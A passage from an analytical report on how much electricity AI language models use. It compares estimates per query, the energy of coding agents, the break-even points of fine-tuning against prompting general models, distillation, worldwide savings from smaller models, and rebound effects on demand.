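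Differences in electricity supply and system boundary may explain part of the gap, so the gap does not show that Mistral's model uses 12 or 35 times as much energy. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) still called Mistral's report the best data available in February 2026, but complained that it does not separate training energy from inference energy.

### Estimates from model size, speed and server power

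The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that a typical query to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, took about 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI assumed about 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the answer takes about 100 trillion operations.

An H100 at full speed and rated power could do this much arithmetic with about 70 joules, whereas the estimate of 0.3 Wh is 1,080 joules. Most of the estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how far below its peak the chip runs and how much power the surrounding equipment draws. OpenAI has also not confirmed the model's size.

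Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, started instead from the response speed that customers can observe. Their formula for one request is, in simplified form,

$$E = \left(\text{delay} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{\text{tokens per second}}\right) \times P_{\text{request}} \times \text{PUE}$$

The delay is the time until the first token appears, and $P_{\text{request}}$ is the share of the server's power that they assign to one request. For large commercial models, they assumed a server with eight GPUs that draw 45% to 60% of their maximum power and handle eight requests at once. With the server's rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, each request draws roughly 600 to 710 watts while it runs. A GPT-4o query with 100 input and 300 output tokens comes to 0.42 Wh, or about two seconds at that power.

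The batch size has a large effect on the result. Jegham and colleagues chose eight as a midpoint, reasoning that companies keep batches below 16 to answer quickly. The same formula would give 0.84 Wh for a batch of four and 0.21 Wh for a batch of 16. If OpenAI ran 64 requests together at the same speed per user, each answer would take about 0.05 Wh. A batch of 64 is plausible, since Chung and colleagues ran 512 conversations at once on a single GPU.

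Speed is also an ambiguous indicator of energy use. A larger batch slows each user's answer but lowers the energy it uses, while the formula assigns more energy to slower answers. Jegham and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini generated tokens 60% more slowly than the larger GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service, and they inferred from statistical tests that OpenAI ran the smaller model on older A100 GPUs. Older GPUs would raise the energy per answer, but larger batches, which could also explain the slower speed, would lower it.

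Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimated energy per request from the output of a whole server in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, later published in *Joule*. They divided the server's power by the number of tokens it generates per second for all users, then multiplied by the length of the answer and the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE). For example, if a server draws 7.14 kilowatts and generates 2,300 tokens per second, each token takes 3.1 joules and a 300-token answer takes 931 joules. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 1,118 joules, or 0.31 Wh.

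Answer length, server power and PUE are not known for commercial models, so the researchers drew 10,000 random combinations of possible values. The token rates came from NVIDIA's benchmarks of fully loaded H100 servers. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long reasoning answers, with a median length of 5,000 tokens, the median was 3.91 Wh, and the middle half lay between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

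The main assumption is that the server is always full. Tests on open models suggest that the method's estimates can be too high or too low by a factor of about two. It gives 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B, while the ML.ENERGY group measured 0.21 Wh on the GPUs alone. For Mixtral 8x22B it gives 0.06 Wh, while a measurement converted to the same number format comes to 0.11 Wh. The estimates for long answers are probably too low, because the method assumes a constant token rate beyond 4,000 tokens, but Qwen 3 32B used twice as much energy per token when reasoning at length.

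The three estimates look closer together than they are, because they assume different answer lengths:

| Estimate | Output tokens assumed | Energy per answer (Wh) | Energy per output token (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 500 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 300 | 0.42 | 5.0 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, large open models | 300 | 0.31 | 3.7 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 per answer and 2.3 per output token. They agree with disclosures from Google and OpenAI that an ordinary chat answer in 2025 took a few tenths of a watt-hour, and they make the older, widely quoted estimate of about 3 Wh look much too high for these services. However, because they describe an average chat answer, they are of limited use to a shop that needs only a one-word output.

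### CLEER

Sustainable AI Group launched a newer method, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), on 29 September 2026. Sasha Luccioni, first author of *Power Hungry Processing*, leads this Montréal research and advisory firm with Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*. The firm has a commercial interest in the method. Its dashboard is free, but Trellis (2026) reports that companies can pay to feed the figures into their carbon accounts.

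The firm measured more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs that varied the hardware, batch size and serving arrangement. It then matched each closed model to open ones with similar performance, which in practice means similar speed (Saporiti, 2026, *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*), and estimated the closed model's energy use from the open models' measured power curves. This assumes that models that respond equally fast use similar amounts of energy, which may be wrong if their batch sizes or chips differ. Testing many configurations gives a better idea of the possible range than assuming a single batch size.

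Sustainable AI Group calibrates its estimates against the few disclosures that exist, so agreement with those disclosures does not independently confirm its method. Its Gemini estimates depend even more closely on disclosed data. Outsiders cannot measure Google's TPUs directly, so the firm starts from Google's own figure for accelerator energy and adjusts it for each model's observed performance.

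The results show that estimated energy for the same task differs by more than a factor of 30 between general-purpose models. The more capable tiers, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, use nearly four times as much on average as lighter ones such as Haiku and Terra. Price is an unreliable substitute for these estimates, since the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one in five comparisons.

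These ratios compare models at a fixed number of tokens. A model that tends to write long answers would look worse if the comparison used its typical answer length. The comparison between tiers covers only general-purpose models, so it may give some evidence about the effect of size but none about fine-tuning.

To estimate emissions, Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes by default that a data centre generates its own electricity from gas, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, and has a PUE of 1.45. Google's 0.24 Wh would cause 0.15 grams of emissions at that intensity, almost seven times the market-based figure of 0.023 grams. Users can change both settings, and the default does not affect the ranking of models that share it.

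The gas assumption may suit some new American sites, whose operators have turned to gas turbines because grid connections are slow, but it describes the average data centre poorly. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) puts the nonrenewable share of data centres' electricity at roughly 65%.

### Coding agents

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code calls the model again at each step of a task, so one instruction from the user can lead to dozens of requests. The 13-fold increase calculated earlier from a GitHub Copilot request covers only the extra context of one such call.

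Claude Code logs the number of tokens it uses but not the energy. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived separate energy figures for new input, cached input and output tokens from Epoch AI's work, then applied them to the logs of real sessions. The climate researcher Zeke Hausfather later used Couch's figures along with two other sets in a post that appeared as Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. The post reports both results:

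| Median Claude Code session | Couch | Hausfather |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 24 | more than 100 |
| Tokens | 592,000 | about 10 million |
| Estimated energy (Wh) | 41 | about 600 (250 to 1,200) |
| Energy per token (J) | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Hausfather's sessions used about 15 times as much energy, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number of tokens. The two estimates give similar energy per token, but this only weakly confirms them because they share some assumptions.

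Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens. This used an estimated 170 kWh (range 70 to 330), or about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt. These sessions were probably well above typical use because they involved heavy data analysis, sometimes with several agents in parallel.

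About 96% of the tokens were context that the agent had already processed and reread from the cache. Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes 10% as much energy as a new one, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price, and used 1% and 25% as bounds. Even the upper bound may be too low. By the SIMPLE law, the cached part of the Copilot request added about a third as much energy as processing it afresh would have. The law omits attention during prefill, and including it would lower that share.

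Sustainable AI Group reports a smaller increase than Hausfather's factor of 600. With the same model, a typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one used more than 100 times as much. A chat session can contain several prompts, which partly explains the difference.

The carbon accounting company Watershed has proposed a framework for companies' AI emissions that puts agents and classifiers on the same scale. According to Skeptical Science, its figures for electricity use range from thousandths of a watt-hour for a text classification task to between 50 and 500 Wh for an agentic workflow. The difference is more than five orders of magnitude, but an agent delivers a finished piece of work, while a classifier produces only a label. The ratio is therefore of little use for judging fine-tuning, though it is a reason not to use a coding agent for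 a task that needs only a one-word answer.

### What a median leaves out

Google's "median prompt" figure is one model's average energy per prompt, not the median across individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average for each model, ranked the models by it, and published the average for the model that served the prompt halfway along the ranking. The figure does not show how much energy use varied among that model's prompts, or anything about the models higher up the ranking.

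Suppose a service sends 70% of prompts to a model that averages 0.24 Wh per prompt, 25% to one that averages 1 Wh, and 5% to a reasoning model that averages 10 Wh. Google's method gives a median of 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.92 Wh, nearly four times as much. If the reasoning model's energy use doubled, the mean would rise to 1.42 Wh and the median would not change.

Google prefers the median because a few prompts that use very large amounts of energy would distort the mean. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but calculating the service's total electricity use requires multiplying the mean by the number of prompts.

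The average is also well above the median in the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues. The median query uses 0.31 Wh, but a billion queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.73 Wh each. Part of the difference comes from an allowance for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, which multiplies the total by 1.31, and the rest comes from long answers. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the average rises to about 1.7 Wh, although the median would move only slightly.

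The published median may be too high for the shop, because asking for one word about a kettle probably uses less energy than the average prompt to the same model. However, the request could use much more if the service sends it to a reasoning model.

### How quickly the figures age

Google reports that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, which implies an earlier figure of about 7.9 Wh. Google attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. The median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, so moving most users to a smaller model would also lower it sharply, even if no model became more efficient.

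A figure from 2025 could thus be far too high for a service in late 2026, or too low, since companies may have switched to larger models or made their models reason more. Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. The group's dashboard also soon fell behind the market. Saporiti noted in October 2026 that it did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4 Argon.

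Updated estimates can also change in scope. In July 2026, Ostrovsky estimated about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, twice Epoch AI's earlier figure. The new figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the doubling does not show that answering a message now takes twice as much electricity.

### Dividing Gemini's figure by a classifier's

Luccioni and colleagues measured about 0.002 Wh per request for fine-tuned text classifiers. Dividing Google's 0.24 Wh by that figure gives 120, which is tempting to read as the energy penalty for using a general-purpose model. The two figures have little in common except the unit:

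| | Fine-tuned classifiers | Gemini Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Task | label a short text | any text prompt |
| Output | one label | an answer of undisclosed length |
| Requests at once | 1 | undisclosed, probably many |
| Hardware | one A100 GPU at work, seven idle | Google's production machines |
| What counts | processor, memory and all eight GPUs | accelerators, processors, memory, idle machines and overhead |
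| Statistic | mean over models and datasets | average of the model that serves the median prompt |
| Year | 2023 | 2025 |

Changing one item at a time shows how unstable the ratio is. By the SIMPLE law, Llama 3.1 8B uses about a sixth as much energy to label a review as to handle an ordinary chat request, so the table applies the same fraction to Gemini. It also assumes that a classifier on a busy server would use a tenth of the measured energy, which is a guess:

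| Change | Calculation (Wh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 ÷ 0.002 | 120 |
| Google's narrower system boundary and most efficient data centres | 0.10 ÷ 0.002 | 50 |
| Gemini writes only a label | 0.04 ÷ 0.002 | 20 |
| The classifier runs on a busy server | 0.24 ÷ 0.0002 | 1,200 |
| A fine-tuned summarisation model replaces the classifier | 0.24 ÷ 0.049 | 5 |

The ratios range from 5 to 1,200. The last row uses the average that Luccioni and colleagues measured for summarisation, so even the choice among fine-tuned models can change the ratio by a factor of more than 20. None of the rows compares models of equal size, so they can't show whether generality itself increases energy use. Using Altman's 0.34 Wh instead of Google's figure would give a ratio of 170, but that comparison has the same faults, and the system boundary for Altman's figure is unknown.

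The 0.24 Wh includes the energy used by the supporting models that classify and route prompts, as well as by the general-purpose model. Some of these supporting models may be small and specialised.

No provider publishes how much energy its general-purpose model and a fine-tuned model each use on the same task. Google could probably make this comparison, because its method already traces electricity use to the individual models behind its assistant. It would have to label the same reviews with both kinds of model, include the same equipment in both energy measurements, and report how many labels each model got right.

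## Calculations over a model's lifetime and across all AI use

Figures per request leave out the energy used in training. A shop that wants a fine-tuned model to classify reviews must first train it. A general-purpose model already exists, and the shop adds practically nothing to its training energy by using it. The fine-tuned model therefore saves energy overall only if it handles enough requests for its savings per request to exceed the energy used to train it.

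### The break-even point

Both options have used the same total energy after

$$N^{*} = \frac{E_{\text{extra}}}{e_{\text{general}} - e_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

requests, where $E_{\text{extra}}$ is the additional training energy and the denominator is the energy saved per request. If the fine-tuned model uses more energy per request than the general one, it never catches up. This is the case for the classifier that had an H100 to itself and received one review a minute.

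Hu and colleagues measured the energy for both training and use in their study of doctors' notes. Fine-tuning BERT took 15.7 kWh of GPU electricity. Running it on the 175 test notes took 0.11 kWh less than running LLaMA-3-8B, or about 0.63 Wh less per note:

$$N^{*} = \frac{15.7 \text{ kWh}}{0.11 \text{ kWh} \div 175} \approx 25{,}000 \text{ notes}$$

A clinic that writes 100 notes a day would reach this point after about eight months, and a hospital that writes 2,000 a day in less than two weeks. Because the published figures are rounded, the true number of notes could be from about 23,000 to 27,000.

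The calculation assumes that a prompted 8-billion-parameter model uses as much energy as the fine-tuned one in the study, which is true if the prompts and answers are equally long. In practice, the prompted model would probably need a longer prompt, so BERT would break even sooner. The prompted model would probably also make more mistakes.

Fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B took only 13.2 kWh, less than fine-tuning the much smaller BERT. The team trained BERT for 20 passes over the notes and LLaMA for two, and for LLaMA they adjusted only small adapters. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on the alternative:

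| Alternative to fine-tuned BERT | Extra training energy for BERT (kWh) | Energy BERT saves per 175 notes (kWh) | Notes to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | 15.7 | 0.11 | 25,000 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | 2.5 | 0.11 | 4,000 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, prompted | 15.7 | 0.78 | 3,500 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, fine-tuned | none (BERT needs 85.5 less) | 0.78 | 0 |

BERT could probably have been trained with much less energy. Training took 97 GPU-hours at an average of about 160 watts, less than half what the GPU drew while training LLaMA-3-8B, so much of the chip was probably idle.

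The energy saved per request matters just as much. By the SIMPLE law, Llama 3.1 8B on a busy server uses about 3.9 joules to label a short review. Even a classifier that used no energy would need to label 14.5 million reviews to recover 15.7 kWh, which would take almost 28 years at one review a minute.

### Counting operations instead of joules

In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) compared fine-tuned and prompted models on Maltese, a language with little training data. They tested 55 general-purpose models of up to 15 billion parameters on 11 tasks, including sorting news articles, translation and summarisation. They also fine-tuned three smaller models: BERTu, a Maltese version of BERT with 126 million parameters, and the multilingual mBERT and mT5-Small. They trained a separate copy for each of the nine tasks that had training data.

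When the general-purpose models received instructions but no examples, they scored below all the fine-tuned models on every task except sentiment analysis, where some beat mBERT. Adding one worked example to the prompt narrowed the gap, but it remained large on most tasks. The fine-tuned models therefore used less computation with no loss of quality.

Micallef and Borg estimated operations, not electricity. Their measure of efficiency is

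$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{score}}{\text{training operations} + \text{operations per request} \times \text{requests}}$$

With few requests, training dominates the cost of a fine-tuned model, and prompting a general-purpose model is more efficient. As requests accumulate, the fine-tuned model pulls ahead. Dividing each fine-tuned model's training operations by the operations it saves per request gives the break-even points:

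| Fine-tuned model | Training (trillions of operations) | Per request (trillions of operations) | Requests to break even with Aya-101 (5.84 trillion per request) | Requests to break even with Llama 3 Instruct 8B (50.6 trillion per request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTu | 15,400 | 0.033 | 2,700 | 300 |
| mBERT | 25,000 | 0.041 | 4,300 | 490 |
| mT5-Small | 7,190 | 0.007 | 1,200 | 140 |

The results for Aya-101 are more useful than those for Llama 3. Aya-101 has 13 billion parameters and had the best overall score of the prompted models. Llama 3 is smaller, but in the paper's table it needs almost nine times as many operations per request. At two operations per parameter per token, this implies inputs of about 3,200 tokens, far longer than for the other models. The paper does not explain the difference. Llama 3 may split Maltese words into more tokens, and the other models may have cut off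 the long European Union documents in two of the tasks.

These break-even points are much lower than the 25,000 notes in the clinical study, partly because operation counts leave out differences in how efficiently models use the hardware. An A100 running at a tenth of its peak speed could do BERTu's 15,400 trillion training operations in about eight minutes. At 400 watts, that would use 0.055 kWh, nearly 300 times less than BERT's training used in the clinical study. The tasks differ, but a gap this large shows that operation counts are a poor guide to the electricity a real training run uses.

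If the shop could train its classifier with 0.055 kWh, it would recover that energy after about 51,000 reviews, or five weeks at one review a minute. The estimate again ignores the energy the classifier uses to process reviews.

Zschache and Hartwig wanted to measure the energy of using language models, and they did not fine-tune the models in their German tests. One reason is that training energy, they write, varies dramatically with the hardware and the training method.

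### How much of a general model's training to count

Someone had to train the general-purpose model too. Luccioni and colleagues calculated how many requests each BLOOMz model would have to answer before its use took as much energy as its training. They took the energy for the original training from records of the BLOOM project and estimated the energy for instruction tuning from training logs:

| Model | Original training (kWh) | Instruction tuning (kWh) | Energy per request (Wh) | Requests to equal training and tuning |
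|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz-560M | 10,505 | 543 | 0.054 | 205 million |
| BLOOMz-1B | 17,052 | 1,081 | 0.062 | 292 million |
| BLOOMz-3B | 25,634 | 3,242 | 0.073 | 396 million |
| BLOOMz-7B | 51,686 | 7,571 | 0.10 | 593 million |

The paper cites an early estimate of roughly ten million daily ChatGPT users. With one request per user per day, BLOOMz-560M would take 20 days to use as much energy answering requests as it used in training, and BLOOMz-7B would take 59. Users had downloaded BLOOMz-560M about 499,000 times by November 2023, so each copy would have had to answer an average of about 410 requests to match the training energy. A busy server would use less energy per request, so it would take more requests to reach that point.

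These numbers compare the energy of training a model with the energy of using that same model, so they are not break-even points between two models. Spread over 205 million requests, BLOOMz-560M's training would add 194 joules to each, as much as the request itself uses, but over ten billion requests it would add only 4 joules to each.

Luccioni and colleagues give no rule for how much of the electricity used in this training to assign to one task. A shop that wants to know how much electricity its own decision adds would count almost none of it, because BigScience had already trained the model. But if every customer reasoned this way, nobody would be responsible for the training, even though companies train new models because they expect customers to use them.

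The alternative is to divide the training energy among all requests. If BLOOMz-560M answered a billion requests in its lifetime and a million of them came from the shop, the shop's share would be about 11 kWh, similar to the 15.7 kWh for fine-tuning BERT on clinical notes. If the model answered only 100 million requests in total, the share would be 110 kWh. A user cannot know the lifetime total in advance.

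If a comparison includes a share of BLOOMz's training in the shop's footprint, it should also include a share of BERT's original training. That share would be tiny because people download BERT so often.

Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that training one model for many tasks can save training energy. Tuning BLOOMz-560M, BigScience's smallest model, to follow instructions took about as much energy as 35 clinical fine-tuning runs of BERT, so fine-tuning more than 35 such classifiers would use more. Luccioni and colleagues argue that heavy use can easily reverse this advantage.

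### Distillation

Developers often make a small model by *distillation*, in which it learns from the outputs of a larger model, the teacher. Lambert and Luccioni measured the energy used at each stage. Their teacher was OLMo-2 32B, an openly published model with 32 billion parameters, and the students had 1, 7 and 13 billion. One method trained the students on text the teacher had generated. Another also gave them the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same students on the original datasets without a teacher.

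The quality score in this table is the average share of the teacher's results that a student achieved on five benchmarks:

| Training method | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 7.0 kWh, quality 0.69 | 19.5 kWh, 0.90 | 34.6 kWh, 0.99 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 16.9 kWh, 0.70 | 28.4 kWh, 0.78 | 42.5 kWh, 0.82 |
| Teacher's text | 16.7 kWh, 0.71 | 28.3 kWh, 0.79 | 40.7 kWh, 0.85 |

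The teacher model used about 11 kWh regardless of the student model's size. For the smallest student, distillation multiplied the total energy by 2.4 and raised quality by only 0.01 to 0.02. For the two larger students, distillation used more energy and gave worse results.

Lambert and Luccioni also estimated that using the students takes 0.27, 0.68 and 1.44 joules per token, from the smallest to the largest. The smallest student would save 0.41 joules per token compared with the 7-billion-parameter one, but only if it could replace the larger model. No distilled student matched the quality of the next larger model trained without a teacher. The distilled 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.70, while the undistilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.90.

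The benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but the smallest student might be good enough for a narrow task such as sorting reviews. If it replaced an existing 7-billion-parameter model, it would recover its 16.9 kWh after about 148 million tokens, or roughly 700,000 reviews at 213 tokens each, including instructions and answer.

The per-token figures come from runs that processed one text at a time. Under the SIMPLE law, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a busy server uses only 0.016 joules more per input token than a 1-billion-parameter one, which would raise the break-even point to almost 4 billion tokens.

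Distillation can use less energy overall than training without a teacher if the teacher's stored probabilities are reused across enough training runs. Each distilled student took slightly less energy to train than a student without a teacher, because it stopped improving sooner. These savings would offset the energy used to produce the probabilities after about ten training runs of the smallest student, five or six of the middle one, or four of the largest.

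### Failed runs, retraining and labels

The published training energy usually covers only the run that worked. If a team needs $k$ runs to get a usable model and a large model labels the training data, the formula becomes

$$N^{*} = \frac{E_{\text{labels}} + k\,E_{\text{run}}}{e_{\text{general}} - e_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

Lambert and Luccioni estimate that all their runs used about 1,300 kWh (about 2,000 GPU-hours at an average of 0.65 kilowatts). One run of each combination in the table would use 235 kWh, so the whole project used about 5.5 times as much. They were comparing methods, and a team building a product with a method it already knows would need fewer trials. But if the clinical team had used 5.5 times its published training energy, the break-even point would rise from 25,000 notes to about 137,000.

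The count starts again whenever the team retrains the model. If the shop changes its complaint categories every three months, the classifier has to save enough energy to offset each retraining before the next one. A clinic that handled fewer than 25,000 notes between retrainings would never recover the 15.7 kWh.

Labelling can add noticeably to energy use. In the German tests, Llama 3.1 70B used 926 joules per text, so labelling 7,000 reviews would take about 1.8 kWh. Longer outputs take more energy. The teacher model in Lambert and Luccioni's study used 10.6 kWh to write answers to about 7,000 prompts, or 1.5 Wh per answer.

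None of these additions matters much for a model in heavy use. *SLM-Bench* (2025), which measures the energy used to fine-tune small language models, notes that running the models often eventually uses more energy than fine-tuning them.

### The worldwide estimate

Companies could also save energy by choosing smaller models that already exist, which needs no extra training. da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimate that this would have cut the energy that AI models use worldwide by 27.8%, or 31.9 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours), in 2025. They reached this figure in several steps:

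1. They selected popular tasks, such as text generation, speech recognition and image classification, that together account for 97.3% of downloads from Hugging Face.
2. For each task, they took published benchmark scores and identified the model with the best score. They then looked for an efficient substitute, the model with the highest score per parameter among those within 5% of the best.
3. They measured the energy use of some models and estimated the rest from the number of parameters, using a curve fitted to tests of image, speech and text models.
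4. They estimated how much people use each model from its downloads, or from website visits for closed models such as GPT-4.
5. They assumed that everyone who uses a model larger than the efficient one switches to it, and calculated the saving for each task. The savings ranged from 1% to 98%.
6. They averaged the savings, weighting each task by its downloads, and applied the result to a forecast of worldwide use that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in 2024. The two published figures imply total use of about 115 terawatt-hours.

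Replacing the best model with the efficient one cuts energy use by 65.8% on average. The estimated worldwide saving is lower because many people already use small models. If everyone switched to the best model, energy use would rise by 111%.

The weighting by downloads is the weakest step. A company can download a model once and send it a billion requests, or download it many times for automated tests and hardly use it. Even if downloads did reflect requests, the average should give more weight to tasks that use more energy. Suppose 90% of requests go to classifiers that use 1 joule per request and could save 10%, while 10% go to chat models that use 100 joules per request and could save half. Weighting by requests gives a saving of 14%, but the true saving is 47%. With other numbers, weighting by requests could overestimate the saving.

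The energy measurements don't allow a better weighting as they stand, because the workload differed between tasks, from one short story for text generation to 100 images for image classification. The estimates from parameter counts also don't account for batch size, reasoning or mixture-of-experts designs, and the number of parameters in a closed model is a guess.

For four tasks, no efficient model met the 5% limit on lost quality, and da Silva Barros and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 18.2%. Mathematical reasoning is not one of the four, but their table shows a loss of 18% there too, with the substitute scoring 18.2 and the best model 22.3. A model with a slightly lower benchmark score can also fail on the requests that matter most to a customer.

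Average quality would nevertheless rise by 4%, according to their estimate, because some widely used models are both larger and worse than the substitutes. Replacing those models would save energy without lowering quality, and users would only have to make the effort of switching. Accepting a larger loss of quality, up to 16.1% on average, would raise the saving to 74%, or about 85 terawatt-hours. The worldwide saving therefore depends at least as much on how much loss of quality users would accept as on the models.

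The study compares large models with smaller ones for the same task, whether or not they are specialised. In text generation, for example, it substitutes a general-purpose chat model with 8 billion parameters for one with 73 billion. The 27.8% is therefore an estimate of what using smaller models could save, with no separate figure for fine-tuning.

### Whether cheaper requests lead to more of them

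The worldwide estimate assumes that people would send the same number of requests after switching to smaller models. But smaller models are cheaper to run, and lower prices may increase use, which economists call the *rebound effect*. If the increase is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the *Jevons paradox*, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that a direct rebound requires both a gain in efficiency and elastic demand.

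The *price elasticity* of demand, $\varepsilon$, measures how strongly use responds to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% lower price leads to about 1% more use. If prices fall in proportion to energy per request and the elasticity is constant, total energy changes by

$$\frac{E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}} = \left(\frac{e_{\text{after}}}{e_{\text{before}}}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Applying this to the 27.8% saving gives very different results:

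| Price elasticity | Change in total energy | Change in terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (use does not respond) | −27.8% | −31.9 |
| 0.5 | −15% | −17 |
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 1.2 | +7% | +8 |

The values 0.5 and 1.2 are estimates for rented cloud computers. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites them because it found no estimates for the underlying computation. The 1.2 estimate describes Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, and the 0.5 estimate comes from a more recent study.

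For language models specifically, the price elasticity of demand appears to be near 1 or below. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied prices and use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. They used daily price differences between companies offering the same model and found short-run elasticities just above 1. But a company that cuts its price takes some of its new business from competitors, so the elasticity of the whole market is probably lower, and the researchers see limited scope for a Jevons paradox in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds little to price, although people used some very cheap and fast models for far more tasks.

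Short-run estimates cannot account for new products that become worthwhile only after prices have fallen for years. Researchers at Meta reported in 2022 that the company's AI electricity demand kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites this as a clear industrial example. Google's monthly token count rose about sevenfold in a year, from 480 trillion in May 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). Energy per token would have had to fall by 86% to keep total energy use constant.

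Better models would attract more use even at constant prices, so growth alone does not prove a rebound. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while prices fell relative to quality. But the estimated response to price ranged from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the method, so the data did not establish even its direction.

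Efficiency has also offset much of the growth in the past. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that the workload of data centres in general grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20–70%, so energy per unit of work must have fallen by 61–73%. The figures do not show how much of the extra work was a response to lower costs. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) projects that AI data centres in the United States will use about 420 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and substantially less if efficiency improves quickly. This projection depends on assumed trends and does not measure how customers respond to prices.

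A rebound also happens only if the saving reaches the customer. OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 after making its serving systems more efficient, though Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Saving electricity alone would hardly affect prices, since electricity was a little over 1% of the price of a GPT-4o request. A small model lowers costs mainly because it needs fewer or cheaper chips.

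For the shop, the rebound is probably small, because cheaper classification does not make customers write more reviews. But the shop might start classifying emails and chat messages as well, or spend the savings on a better model for another task. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, but the average price developers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 because they moved to more capable models.
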